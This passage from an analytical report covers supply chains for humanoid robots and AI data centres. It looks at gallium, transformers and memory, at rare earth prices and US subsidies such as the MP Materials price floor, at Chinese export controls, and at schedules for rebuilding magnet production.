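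Nassar, Graedel and Harper (2015), in *By-product metals are technologically essential but have problematic supply*, examined 62 metals and similar elements and found that 38, including dysprosium and terbium, are produced mostly as by-products of mining other materials.

But the amount of ore does not limit supply today. Frenzel, in *An abundance of key elements*, estimated from 2014 data that producers could raise output of both gallium and germanium at least fivefold with the prices and technology of the time. They lacked extraction equipment at refineries and smelters. Less than 3% of the germanium in zinc ores reaches the market, according to *Leaching of liquation-feeding furnace dross as a first step for germanium recovery*.

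Companies hesitate to install the equipment because the markets are small. At the average US import price of $580 a kilogram, a year's world gallium output is worth about $520 million, and a single large plant could depress the price. Higher prices should increase the supply of gallium more than that of germanium. Frenzel found that they would make gallium worth extracting from much more bauxite, but that further price rises would add little germanium from zinc ores once smelters were equipped to treat the richer concentrates.

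A new gallium plant in Western Australia depends on government money. Alcoa and the Japanese trading company Sojitz broke ground on it in August 2026 at Alcoa's Wagerup alumina refinery (Semiconductor Today's *Ground broken on Alcoa-Sojitz Gallium Recovery Project in Western Australia*). The US government is investing about $174 million in the plant, which should produce 100 tonnes a year (Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa’s alumina refinery*). At $580 a kilogram, its yearly sales would be $58 million. Alcoa's chief executive has said the company knew for years that it could extract gallium from its process (AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*).

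One such plant could supply both the gallium that US manufacturers use and the gallium in the wafers that the country imports. The manufacturers use about 19 tonnes a year, and the 110 tonnes of gallium arsenide wafers imported in 2025 contained about 53 tonnes more. The United States and its allies would still need factories to make the wafers.

The chips in robots would add little to demand for gallium. If each robot had 30 joints with six gallium nitride transistors per joint, and each transistor had an active layer 5 square millimetres in area and 5 micrometres thick, the joint electronics of a million robots would contain about 23 kg of gallium. Even if manufacturing wasted nine-tenths of the metal, making these transistors would take only 230 kg. The robots' magnets could matter more, because some magnet makers add a little gallium to NdFeB alloys to raise coercivity. If gallium made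 up 0.3% of the magnets' weight, a million robots would need about 10 tonnes, or 1% of world output.

### Transformers, inverters and cooling

A large data centre takes electricity from the grid at 100,000 volts or more, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so the lines lose less energy as heat. A transformer lowers the voltage using two sets of coils around a steel core, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of the voltages. Smaller transformers lower the voltage further, and power supplies convert the alternating current to direct current for the servers.

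American buyers typically wait two to four years for a large power transformer, compared with about a year before 2020. The order spends most of that time in the manufacturer's queue, because building the transformer takes only months. Each transformer is made to order and can weigh several hundred tonnes. Workers wind much of the coil by hand, dry the coils for days in a vacuum oven and test the finished unit at high voltage.

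Transformer manufacturers also need steel whose crystals all point the same way, which reduces energy loss in the transformer's core. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer of this steel. Leading transformer makers include Siemens Energy in Germany, HD Hyundai Electric in South Korea, TBEA in China, and Hitachi Energy, which is based in Switzerland and owned by Japan's Hitachi.

Inverters turn direct current into alternating current. Solar farms and large batteries need them to feed the grid, data centres use them in backup power systems, and the drive board in a robot joint is a small inverter. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, supply more than half the world's solar inverters, and the United States has moved to ban Chinese ones. European, Japanese and American companies also make inverters, so the main obstacles to replacing Chinese inverters are price and the supply of power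 transistors.

Almost all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. In the newest AI servers, pumped liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips, and the heat is carried to chillers or cooling towers. Removing one megawatt of heat takes about 24 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. Vertiv in the United States, Schneider Electric in France and Asia Vital Components in Taiwan are major suppliers. Pumps, pipes and heat exchangers are ordinary industrial products, so cooling equipment should be easier to expand than chips or transformers.

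### Chips and power for one million robots

This example assumes round numbers because robot makers differ widely and rarely publish these details. Each robot has an AI chip of 450 square millimetres and 128 gigabytes of memory, about as much as the most powerful robot computers now on sale. It draws an average of 500 watts for 16 hours a day, and its charger is 90% efficient. For every ten robots there is one AI processor in a data centre, made of two 800-square-millimetre chips with 200 gigabytes of HBM. Each processor uses 1.5 kilowatts around the clock, including its share of the server, network and cooling.

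A 300 mm wafer holds about 125 of the robot chips or 65 of the data centre chips, allowing for waste at the round edge. The totals below are based on 70% of the robot chips and 60% of the data centre chips working.

| | In the robots | In data centres |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1 million | 200,000, in 100,000 processors |
| Advanced wafers | 11,400 | 5,100 |
| Memory | 128 million GB | 20 million GB of HBM |
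| Average power | 370 MW | 150 MW |
| Electricity per year | 3.2 TWh | 1.3 TWh |

TSMC originally planned an Arizona plant with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, which could produce all 16,500 wafers in about 25 days if it had no other customers. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to IEA figures quoted by Crux Investor, and the robots and their data centres together would use about 1% as much. The data centres' 150 megawatts would require two or three large transformers, including a spare. The robots would charge at thousands of sites, most of which already have a grid connection.

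Memory would be the most expensive problem. The robots would need as much of it as 16 million phones with 8 gigabytes each, which is manageable because phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year. But each robot's 128 gigabytes would take 64 of the 16-gigabit chips whose price Herbst reports. Those 64 chips would have cost about $560 in October 2025 and $3,070 in September 2026. The increase of about $2,500 equals an eighth of the industry's $20,000 target for all of a robot's parts. A robot that needed only 32 gigabytes would use about $770 of memory at the September price. These prices are only a guide, because robots use a different, low-power type of memory.

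The number of robots per data centre processor is the least certain assumption. If every robot needed its own processor, the data centres would need 51,000 wafers, 200 million gigabytes of HBM and 1.5 gigawatts of power. The HBM would take several times as much wafer area as the memory in the robots, and customers have already reserved much of the industry's output. Robot makers can avoid most of this demand by running more of the software on the robots.

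The electricity figures are for a fleet of a million robots, while the chip figures are for each million robots built. If manufacturers built a million robots a year and each lasted ten years, the fleet would eventually need ten times the power in the table.

### Rare earths in servers and power equipment

Servers contain very little rare earth material. Their main magnets are in cooling fans and hard disks, and many AI servers have few or no hard disks. If a server with eight AI processors has 20 fans with 10 grams of NdFeB magnets each, the 12,500 servers in the example contain 2.5 tonnes of magnets, compared with 3,250 tonnes in the million robots. Chip factories also use rare earths that don't end up in the server, such as cerium oxide for polishing wafers and yttrium oxide for protecting the walls of etching chambers.

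Transformers, inverters and solar panels need no rare earth magnets, but some wind turbines need a lot. A turbine whose rotor drives the generator without a gearbox contains around 600 kg of magnets per megawatt. If such turbines supplied all the electricity in the example and produced an average of 40% of their maximum output, the robots would need 1,300 megawatts of turbines, containing about 780 tonnes of magnets. That is nearly a quarter of the amount in the robots, and a country short of magnets could avoid this extra demand by choosing another source of power.

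## Prices, export controls and government support

Companies outside China have built every kind of plant in the magnet chain, but only a few, because rare earth prices can fall below the companies' costs before a new plant opens.

### Chinese costs and a small, volatile market

Chinese producers have undercut American ones since the 1980s. *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025), a commentary from the Colorado School of Mines, attributes their current advantage to decades of practice and to policies that give Chinese companies cheap capital. It estimates that MP Materials spent $50 to $60 to produce a kilogram of NdPr oxide in 2025. In 2024, the company sold NdPr for an average of $51 a kilogram and lost $65 million.

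The market for NdPr oxide is small by mining industry standards. A year's world supply is worth about $7 billion at the average 2025 price of $69 a kilogram. *US Can Produce Rare Earths If China Stops Exports* (Haughey, 2025) quotes Jack Lifton of the Critical Minerals Institute as saying that global mining companies such as Rio Tinto don't want to mine rare earths. Melissa Sanderson, a board member of the exploration company American Rare Earths, told Haughey that US banks tend not to lend to companies trying to turn a deposit into a mine.

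Prices can also change quickly. MP Materials received $47 a kilogram in the third quarter of 2024 and $59 a year later, according to *MP Materials Q3 2025 slides*. In the third quarter of 2026, it received about $100. The Chinese price fell by 11% in May 2026, from 772,500 to 687,500 yuan a tonne. Shanghai Metals Market's *Off-Season Dragged Down Rare Earth Prices in May* (2026) attributes the fall to weak seasonal demand while Chinese output and imports were rising.

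Such swings happen partly because neither supply nor demand responds much to price in the short run. Refineries take years to build, and carmakers don't buy many more magnets when magnets get cheaper. A small surplus can therefore push the price down a long way. Decisions by a few Chinese companies also affect costs throughout the industry. Li (2026), in *China rare-earth price dip ends seven-quarter rally*, reports that China's largest suppliers lowered their concentrate price for the third quarter of 2026, the first cut in eight quarters.

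### How a lower price turns profit into loss

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to build a refinery that makes 5,000 tonnes of NdPr oxide a year. Repaying the loan over ten years at 8% interest costs $149 million a year. Running costs are $55 a kilogram, the middle of the range for MP Materials. The other figures are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| NdPr oxide price per kg | Yearly sales | Running costs | Loan payments | Profit or loss |
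|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $550m | $275m | $149m | $126m profit |
| $100 | $500m | $275m | $149m | $76m profit |
| $85 | $425m | $275m | $149m | $1m profit |
| $60 | $300m | $275m | $149m | $124m loss |
| $51 | $255m | $275m | $149m | $169m loss |

The refinery needs about $85 a kilogram to break even. At $60, it would still earn more than its running costs, so the owner would keep it open but could not repay the loan. Older refineries that have paid off their loans can operate at this price for years, and their output helps keep the price low.

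An investor who decides to build a refinery when the price is $100 can't know what the price will be when the refinery opens several years later. Other investors see the same high price, so several plants may open at about the same time. The example refinery alone would add about 5% to world supply.

### What each kind of support does

Under a price floor, the government guarantees a producer a minimum price and pays the difference whenever the market price is lower. Paul Wong and Jacob White of the investment firm Sprott, cited in *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026), argue that a lender can infer little from today's price about what a refinery will earn once it opens. A guaranteed minimum lets the lender calculate whether the refinery could repay its loan even in a year of low prices.

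An offtake agreement protects a producer against having no customers, but it guarantees revenue only if the buyer also agrees to a minimum price. Lifton told Haughey he was surprised that carmakers had not joined together to buy magnets, since they all need them.

Government loans make construction cheaper to finance. In the example, cutting the interest rate from 8% to 5% would save $20 million a year, or $4 per kilogram of oxide. Extending the loan to 20 years as well would save $69 million a year, or $14 per kilogram. The refinery would then break even at about $71 per kilogram, so it would still lose money at $60. A construction grant also doesn't guarantee a profit when prices are low. The US government gave a grant to a cobalt mine in Idaho, but its owner, Jervois, suspended operations when prices were low.

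A government can also buy shares in a producer. The company doesn't have to repay the money, and taxpayers benefit if the shares rise. But the government then has a financial interest in one company while setting rules for its competitors.

Governments stockpile material by buying it in normal times and release it in an emergency. The purchases give producers another customer, but sales from the stockpile lower prices during a shortage, when new producers would otherwise earn the most. CSIS reports that the United States has added $2 billion to its National Defense Stockpile and started Project Vault, a separate stockpile for the wider economy.

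Tariffs raise the price of imports, so magnet buyers, rather than taxpayers, pay for the support. Importers can easily avoid a tariff on Chinese magnets if they can buy magnets made in another country from cheap Chinese oxide, or import the magnets inside finished motors. In *MP Materials announces transformational partnership with the US Department of Defense*, Adamas Intelligence therefore expects the United States to consider tariffs on allies that remain open to Chinese suppliers. In February 2026 the United States and Japan agreed to work towards border-adjusted price floors, which would typically add a charge to cheap imports to bring their price up to an agreed minimum.

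A purchasing rule creates customers who must buy from approved countries even at a higher price. From 1 January 2027, US defence contractors may not use rare earth materials or magnets from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. CSIS doubted in spring 2026 that contractors could comply without much more production outside China. *US faces new pressure to build weapons without China's rare earth magnets* (Tang, Funk and Ngowi, 2026) reports that the White House is also pressing contractors to build weapons faster, because the war in the Middle East has reduced munitions stocks.

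The rule does not apply to robots for civilian customers. Lifton estimates that defence accounts for only about an eighth of US magnet demand, so the rule can support a few magnet plants at most.

### The Pentagon's contract with MP Materials

In July 2025 the US defence department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, with rights that could raise its stake to 15%. It also lent the company $150 million for heavy rare earth separation and guaranteed a price of $110 a kilogram for NdPr for ten years. At the time, Argus put the Chinese price at about $63.

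The guarantee took effect on 1 October 2025. It covers the NdPr in concentrate, oxide and metal, whether MP Materials sells it, stores it or uses it in its own magnets. When a benchmark market price is below $110, the Pentagon pays the difference. Because the payment depends on the benchmark rather than the price MP Materials actually receives, the company still gains by selling for more than the benchmark. If the market price rises above $110, the company keeps the difference at first. Once its new magnet plant in Texas reaches its target capacity, the Pentagon will receive 30% of the amount above $110, according to Quartr's *MP Materials (MP) Status Update summary* (2026).

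The table applies these terms to 4,000 tonnes of NdPr a year, about the rate at which MP Materials produced oxide in the third quarter of 2026. It assumes that the company sells at the benchmark price.

| | Market price $60 | Market price $120, before the new plant reaches target capacity | Market price $120, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays per kg | $60 | $120 | $120 |
| Pentagon pays MP Materials per kg | $50 | $0 | $0 |
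| MP Materials pays the Pentagon per kg | $0 | $0 | $3 |
| MP Materials keeps per kg | $110 | $120 | $117 |
| Yearly payment on 4,000 t | Pentagon pays $200m | None | MP Materials pays $12m |

If the price were $120, the Pentagon would need almost 17 years to recover what it would pay in one year at $60. It could gain more from its shares in MP Materials, which rose from $30 to $63 within two weeks of the announcement.

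Actual payments under the guarantee have fallen as the market price has risen. MP Materials recorded $51.0 million from the guarantee in the fourth quarter of 2025. Its mining and refining division earned $40.3 million before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items. Without the guarantee, the division would have lost about $11 million on that measure. The payment was large partly because it also covered stored material. If the benchmark was close to the $62 a kilogram that MP Materials received, the payment covered about 1,060 tonnes, nearly twice the 562 tonnes the company sold.

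Payments fell to $42.3 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $8.1 million in the third. By then the division was earning $47.8 million on the same measure and would have been profitable without the guarantee. Griffin reports that MP Materials expects payments of about $8 per kilogram sold in the fourth quarter.

The contract also guarantees a buyer for all the magnets from the new Texas plant for ten years. Sources disagree about the plant's capacity. Kannan and colleagues put it at 7,000 tonnes a year and reach the widely quoted 10,000 by including the existing Fort Worth plant, after its expansion to 3,000 tonnes. Argus also gives 10,000 tonnes as the company's total. However, *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy*, an analysis from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, attributes all 10,000 tonnes to the new plant. The new plant would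 make enough magnets for about 2.2 million robots a year at 7,000 tonnes, or 3.1 million at 10,000 tonnes.

The Pentagon also shares in the profits. Kannan and colleagues report that it receives the first $30 million of yearly earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) above $140 million, and half of anything above $170 million. If earnings were $200 million, it would receive $45 million.

### Where the US money has gone

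CSIS counted over $7.3 billion in US government commitments to rare earth projects by spring 2026. The deals it describes individually add up to about $7.1 billion.

| Source and form of support | Amount | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank, letters of intent | $3.7bn | Mines in Australia, Wyoming and Greenland |
| Commerce Department, letter of intent | $1.6bn | USA Rare Earth's Texas mine and Oklahoma magnet plant |
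| Defence department, loans, shares and other funding | $1.2bn | MP Materials, Vulcan Elements |
| Development Finance Corporation, pledge | $0.6bn | Serra Verde in Brazil |

About three-quarters of this money was in letters of intent, which normally become binding only after further checks and negotiation. But the table excludes the price guarantee for MP Materials, which could cost $2 billion over ten years if the market price stayed at $60 and output at 4,000 tonnes a year. The count also excludes later support, such as the $500 million loan to Phoenix Tailings.

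CSIS argues that production in tonnes is a better measure of success than the amount of money promised. In 2025 the United States produced 8,900 tonnes of rare earth compounds and metals, about a third of what it used. Of the 18,100 tonnes it imported, 71% came from China.

Some of the new supply has no American customer yet. *Billions in US-funded rare earths are Asia-bound* (Jamasmie, 2026) reports that US-backed producers sell much of their output to Japan and South Korea because American magnet manufacturing has not caught up. Industrial Info Resources reports that magnet companies are also going abroad because the US market is slow.

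By contrast, MP Materials' chief executive, Jim Litinsky, says the company's new Texas plant has contracts for all its planned output and that customers have asked for more. MP Materials has the Pentagon's guarantee and large customers such as General Motors and Apple. A newer company has to win customers one at a time, usually at a higher price than Chinese suppliers charge.

### China's export controls

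China has used both licences and bans. Under a licensing system, an exporter has to apply to the government for permission, and officials can delay or refuse a shipment without banning the product. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Introduced | What the rules cover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
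| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for foreign products with traces of Chinese rare earths, and controls on some industrial diamonds and battery technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China announced the April 2025 rules two days after President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods. Within weeks, carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan reported shortages.

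After a 90-day truce, China announced the much wider October rules, which would have let Beijing block sales between two other countries. For example, it could have blocked the sale of a Japanese motor to an American robot maker if the motor contained even traces of Chinese rare earths. The rules also covered Chinese specialists and technology, and China had already confiscated some specialists' passports, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy.

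After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate extension later that month covered gallium, germanium and antimony and kept the easier reviews for some graphite products, according to Open Magazine.

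The April 2025 licence requirements remained in force throughout, although AsiaOne's report could be read as saying that China paused them too. Chinese officials have issued licences unevenly since the truce, according to CSIS. In November 2025, magnet shipments to Europe were 60% higher than a year earlier, while US imports fell by 11%. Yttrium, which protects the hot parts of jet engines, was even harder to obtain. China sent the United States 17 tonnes between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tonnes in the eight months before the controls.

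The controls have split the market into two price zones. In November 2026, high-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and $9 in China. The gap is a strong incentive to produce yttrium outside China, but most of it could disappear if Chinese officials started issuing export licences freely.

### The US ban on foreign robots and inverters

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, announced a ban on imports of new finished humanoids, four-legged robots and power inverters. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) reports that the ban applies to foreign-made products in general. Reuters' *Trump administration to ban new Chinese robots and inverters* (2026), written just before the announcement, describes it as a ban on Chinese products. If the broader description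 is right, German and South Korean robot makers would also have to build their new models in the United States to sell them there.

The government's main stated reason was security. A White House task force concluded that foreign robots could create a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure. Officials told Reuters that they also wanted to protect the expansion of AI from disruption and data theft, and to encourage companies to manufacture in the United States.

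The ban protects American humanoid makers from the Chinese competitors that dominate the world market. But neither report mentions a ban on magnets, gears or actuators. A company could therefore comply by assembling robots in the United States from Chinese parts, which would leave it just as exposed to Chinese export controls.

American robot factories buy magnets, while imported robots arrive with magnets installed. If the ban led American factories to build an extra 100,000 humanoids a year, they would need about 325 tonnes of magnets. That is modest compared with the capacity of the magnet plants now planned. Higher robot prices could also lead American companies to buy fewer robots.

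### The case for subsidy

Supporters of subsidy can point out that securing magnets costs little compared with a stopped production line. Paying $110 a kilogram instead of $60 for a robot's 1.77 kg of NdPr oxide adds about $90, or 0.3% of the parts cost of even a cheap humanoid. A single company has little reason to pay the extra if its competitors keep buying from China, so the government may have to pay it.

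CSIS also argues that having its own supply of rare earths would give the United States more diplomatic freedom, because it has repeatedly held back from using tariffs and export controls when it needed Chinese rare earths. The Center on Global Energy Policy thinks rare earths suit this kind of support unusually well, because the market is small and the defence industry depends on them. Price guarantees for larger markets could cost taxpayers far more.

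Government support has also attracted private money. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs committed $1 billion in loans for MP Materials' new magnet plant as part of the 2025 deal, and Apple announced a $500 million investment within a week. MP Materials expects its costs to fall to $40 a kilogram at full capacity. If they do, it could cover its costs at a price of $60 without government support, although it would earn much less than it does under the guarantee.

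### The case against

One objection is that the support may never end. Kannan and colleagues warn that Chinese producers could keep prices low and put the US government under pressure to extend the guarantee beyond ten years. The guaranteed price is also generous, at about twice MP Materials' estimated costs. A government could instead ask companies to bid the lowest guaranteed price they would accept, as Britain does for wind farms, but this works poorly when only one company has a large working mine.

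Supporting one company also makes it harder for others to compete. A rival without a guarantee has to cover its costs at the market price, while MP Materials can sell at that price and still receive $110. Kannan and colleagues note that competitors nonetheless welcomed the deal, probably because they hoped for similar support.

The price guarantee covers NdPr but not heavy rare earths, which are scarcer outside China. Kannan and colleagues calculate that Mountain Pass could recover less than 20 tonnes of dysprosium a year even after expanding its output, while 10,000 tonnes of high-performance magnets could need 50 to 1,000 tonnes of heavy rare earths. The $150 million loan pays for separation equipment but not for more ore.

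Trade with allies could provide security at a lower cost, because Japan already has experienced magnet makers and Lynas already has refineries. On this view, sending US-funded oxide to Japan makes sense as long as the magnets come back to the United States. The US government has also agreed to buy oxides from Lynas at a minimum price of $110. But allies are vulnerable too. CSIS reports that China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2026 to discourage Japanese support for Taiwan.

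Stockpiles are another cheap alternative. At $100 a kilogram, enough NdPr oxide for a million robots would cost about $177 million. But oxide is useful only to a country that has metal and magnet plants, or has an ally that does. Finished magnets are hard to stockpile because each robot design needs its own shapes and grades. A stockpile is therefore better suited to a cut-off of a few months than to one lasting years.

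Some economists think Chinese controls will lead to new supply without much government support. Antonio Graceffo told Haughey that a permanent cut-off would be good for the United States in the long run because it would force industry to find a solution. Ian Lange, who co-wrote the commentary on the MP Materials contract, said some manufacturers expected to manage with substitutes. *Rare Earth Production in the US Shows Signs of Life* (Gold, 2026) suggests that China may have overestimated its leverage, and CSIS thinks the controls have backfired by pushing other countries to cooperate.

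Prices have risen since the export controls began, which has helped producers outside China. But much of the new investment has come from governments, so it doesn't show that private companies would have invested on their own. Wong and White also argue that the missing refineries, metal plants and magnet factories can't be built quickly, even when prices are high.

The argument is strongest for a permanent cut-off, which would assure investors that Chinese competition would not return. But China's controls are temporary and uncertain, and it has recently extended their suspensions by only two months at a time. Because China can lift its controls much faster than a company can build a refinery, investors may still need a guaranteed price even when the market price is high.

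## How long rebuilding the whole chain would take

A country that finished each stage before starting the next would need about 19 years to get from an explored deposit to a working robot factory. If it built all the stages at once, the slowest would take about 6 years to open, and reaching full output would take longer. Published estimates range from 3 to 20 years, partly because they treat overlap between stages differently and partly because they describe different goals.

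### How stage times combine

Goldman Sachs analysts, cited in *China strikes at West's softest rare earths spot*, estimate that it takes around five years to build a refinery and bring it to full output. *China's rare earths dominance overshadows Trump's talks with Xi* (Gulf Times, 2026) reports that MP Materials began delivering magnets to General Motors in September 2026, almost four and a half years after construction began at Fort Worth. The company expected to ship its first saleable magnets in the last quarter of the year, so the September deliveries may have been for final tests.

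| Stage | Time | Case or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mine at an explored deposit | 6 years | World average plus a two-year review |
| Refinery | 5 years | Goldman Sachs, including ramp-up |
| Metal plant | 1½ years | Phoenix Tailings' construction plan |
| Magnet plant | 4½ years | MP Materials, including qualification |
| Robot factory | 2 years | Typical new factory in the West |
| Chip plant | 4½ years | TSMC in Arizona, from announcement |

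The chip plant needs nothing from the rare earth mine, so a company can build it separately. The other five stages form a line. If companies build them one after another, the times add up:

6 + 5 + 1.5 + 4.5 + 2 = 19 years

If companies build them together, only the longest time counts:

max(6, 5, 1.5, 4.5, 2) = 6 years

Each year of delay at the mine then delays the whole chain by a year. Work on the metal plant could start four and a half years after the mine project begins and still finish in time.

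The six-year figure is too low for two reasons. First, a new mine does not produce its planned output immediately. Second, the later plants need material for trial runs before the mine opens, so they have to buy it elsewhere. When the new mine's ore arrives, the refinery has to adjust its process, and customers may want to test the product again.

Private financing also tends to make companies build the stages in sequence. The IEA notes that customers usually want proof that a process works before signing a long contract, while developers must spend heavily before they have any certain income. BCG's *Five steps for solving the rare earth metals shortage* allows two years for funding and contracts and three for construction. If the owners of the four later plants each waited for the previous stage to work before raising money, the 19 years could become 27. Government guarantees like the one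 for MP Materials let companies start before the rest of the chain exists.

### Magnets from existing mines and allied ore

The three schedules below each aim to produce enough magnets for a million robots a year. All start in January 2027 and assume that people, not robots, do the construction. A million robots need 3,250 tonnes of magnets, which require about 1,770 tonnes of NdPr oxide (without recycling) and 60 tonnes of dysprosium.

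The quickest option is to use mines that already operate. Mountain Pass now separates about 4,000 tonnes of NdPr oxide a year, but it could supply less than 20 tonnes of dysprosium. The rest of the dysprosium would have to come from Serra Verde in Brazil or from Lynas.

| Step | Period | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rare earth separation settles down | 2027 | MP Materials' first circuits started in late 2026 |
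| Metal plant | January 2027 to mid-2028 | 18 months of construction |
| Robot and actuator factories | 2027 to 2028 | Two years |
| Magnet plant | Until the end of 2028 | MP Materials' target for Northlake |
| Qualification by robot makers | 2029 | One year |
| Magnet ramp-up | 2030 | One year to reach a third of capacity |

Magnets for a million robots a year would then be available by the end of 2030, four years after the start. That date depends almost entirely on the magnet plant. If its presses or diffusion machines arrived two years late, the date would slip to the end of 2032. But if Serra Verde reached its planned output in 2029 instead of 2027, the date would stay the same, provided the magnet plant had enough dysprosium in stock for its test batches.

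Robot makers may not be able to buy from Northlake, because MP Materials says it has contracts for all the plant's planned output. A company that started another plant in January 2027 and matched the Fort Worth plant's pace would make trial magnets after 33 months and deliver to customers 20 months later. If ramp-up took another year, it would reach the goal in mid-2032.

This schedule also relies on imported gears. Even if reducer output quadruples by 2030, as Denain and Rivière expect, American robot makers would have to buy a large part of the world's supply.

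### A domestic mine for heavy rare earths

A fully domestic chain could still get its NdPr from Mountain Pass, but it would need a new source of dysprosium. If a company already had a well-studied American deposit, the environmental review would take until the end of 2028, the decision to build until mid-2030 and construction until late 2032. Serra Verde will take about three years to go from opening to planned output if it keeps to its current timetable. At that pace, the new mine would reach planned output in late 2035, nearly nine years after the start.

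The refinery would not delay this schedule. If work on it also began in 2027, it would be ready at the end of 2031, and its operators would have time to practise on imported material. Robot makers could test the first magnets while the mine was still increasing its output.

The completion date depends most on whether the company starts with an explored deposit. If it first had to find and explore one, opening a mine would take 15.7 years on average, and the chain would not be complete until late 2045. With a deposit already explored, a lawsuit that stopped work for two years would delay completion to late 2037, while an environmental review completed in a month would bring it forward to late 2033.

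A larger mine could also supply enough sooner. If output rises steadily over three years, a mine designed for twice the necessary amount would reach that amount halfway through its ramp-up, in spring 2034. But the owner would have to pay for the extra capacity and find customers outside robotics for its output.

A suitable deposit may not be ready. Simon Jowitt, who directs the Nevada Bureau of Mines and Geology, told Mining Technology that none of the American projects looked to him like the next big rare earth mine. He estimates that the concentration of rare earths in one Wyoming coal deposit is about one-hundredth of that at Mountain Pass. Mike Schaffner of Graphite One, which has found rare earths in garnets at its graphite deposit in Alaska, says each site will probably need a slightly different process. Pilot tests could add years before the environmental review begins.

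There are two ways to avoid the wait for a mine. Producers of titanium sands in the southeastern United States could recover more monazite and xenotime, and the completion date would then depend on the refinery. Robot makers could also fit their cooler joints with magnets that contain no heavy rare earths. If all the joints could use them, the domestic chain would take no longer than the one that uses allied ore.

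### Making the machines and chemicals as well

The longest schedule ends when a country can build and run a new magnet plant with its own equipment. The country would need makers of strip casters, sintering furnaces, magnet presses, diffusion machines and gear grinders, as well as plants that produce acids and extractants. Published estimates for rebuilding the rare earth chain generally omit this equipment industry, so the times here are rough assumptions.

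If machine makers need three years to develop and test prototypes and two more to expand production, they could equip a magnet plant from January 2032. At Fort Worth's pace, the plant would produce trial magnets in late 2034, deliver to customers in mid-2036 and reach the goal in mid-2037. The new mine would be ready by then. Acid and extractant plants should be ready too, because the chemical industry already knows how to build them.

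However, machine makers may not start in 2027. A firm has little reason to design a diffusion machine for one or two customers, particularly if they can buy a proven one from Japan or Europe. If development waited until 2031, when the first large magnet plants were running and their owners were considering their next machines, the date would move to mid-2041. The IEA reports that grain-boundary diffusion is highly patented, so a new machine maker might also need a licence or a different method.

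These dates are based on the machine makers being able to buy bearings and electronic controls from allies. They also exclude the machines that make advanced chips. A country could need decades to build those machines entirely at home.

| Schedule | Goal reached | Most influential assumption | Date if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing mines and allied ore | End of 2030 | Magnet machines arrive on time | End of 2032, if two years late |
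| New domestic heavy rare earth mine | Late 2035 | The deposit is already explored | Late 2045 |
| Own machines and chemicals | Mid-2037 | Machine development starts in 2027 | Mid-2041, if it starts in 2031 |

### Shortages of people and equipment

Building in parallel works only if the projects don't compete for the same people and machines. The IEA finds a shortage of skilled workers in every country outside China. Each stage also needs its own specialists, since an engineer who can balance a separation plant can't necessarily run a sintering furnace. *The US Is Still A Decade Away*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that few people in the US have experience in separation and processing.

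Suppose a country has two experienced separation teams, and each takes three years to start up a plant and train a second team.

| Years from the start | Plants running | Teams available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 14 | 16 |

Building eight plants would take nine years instead of three, even with unlimited money. Making a million robots a year would not require eight plants, but replacing Chinese supply for cars, wind turbines and electronics might. The IEA estimates that to meet their own needs in 2035, countries outside China would have to expand refining capacity fourfold and magnet capacity sixfold, on top of the expansions already planned at existing sites.

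Better training could shorten the cycle. The US National Energy Technology Laboratory and USA Rare Earth have signed a letter of intent to develop a digital twin, a computer model of a real plant, for heavy rare earth separation. Operators could use the model to see how a mistake spreads through the tanks without spoiling weeks of production. They would still need time in a real plant to learn the faults the model leaves out.

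Buyers face similar queues for equipment. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* lists strip casters, electrolysis cells, separation cells, alignment presses and diffusion machines among the bottlenecks and reports that buyers outside China can wait several years. If four magnet plants each ordered five diffusion machines from a supplier that could make five a year, the last plant would get its machines in the fourth year. China's export controls of December 2023 also cover technology and equipment for nearly every stage, so buyers can't count on Chinese suppliers to shorten the queue.

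A two-year equipment delay at the magnet plant would push back the schedule based on existing mines by two years. It would not affect the schedule that includes a new mine, because the magnet plant would still be ready long before the mine reached full output. The shortages therefore matter most when a country tries to rebuild quickly or in large volumes.

### Three years: one company's magnets

The most optimistic estimate comes from Matt Sloustcher, an executive at MP Materials, who said in December 2025 that the company would have "significant magnet capacity online" within three years, according to S&P Global. That fits the company's plan to make the first magnets at Northlake in late 2028. Sloustcher gave no tonnage, and he expected dependence on China to end only as MP Materials expanded further and other companies also invested.

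JBizNews' *A Decade of Dependence* (2026) puts MP Materials' expected magnet output in 2028 at about 1,000 tonnes. That would be enough for around 300,000 robots, but it is only 6% of the 17,000 tonnes that Jack Lifton thinks the United States needs each year. The figure may leave out the planned expansion at Fort Worth. MP Materials has an interest in showing fast progress, and it delivered its first magnets about a year later than planned.

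President Trump said in November 2025 that the United States could end its reliance on Chinese rare earths within 18 months, or by May 2027. Magnet plants that open in early 2027 would still have to qualify their products.

### 95% by 2030: four metals added together

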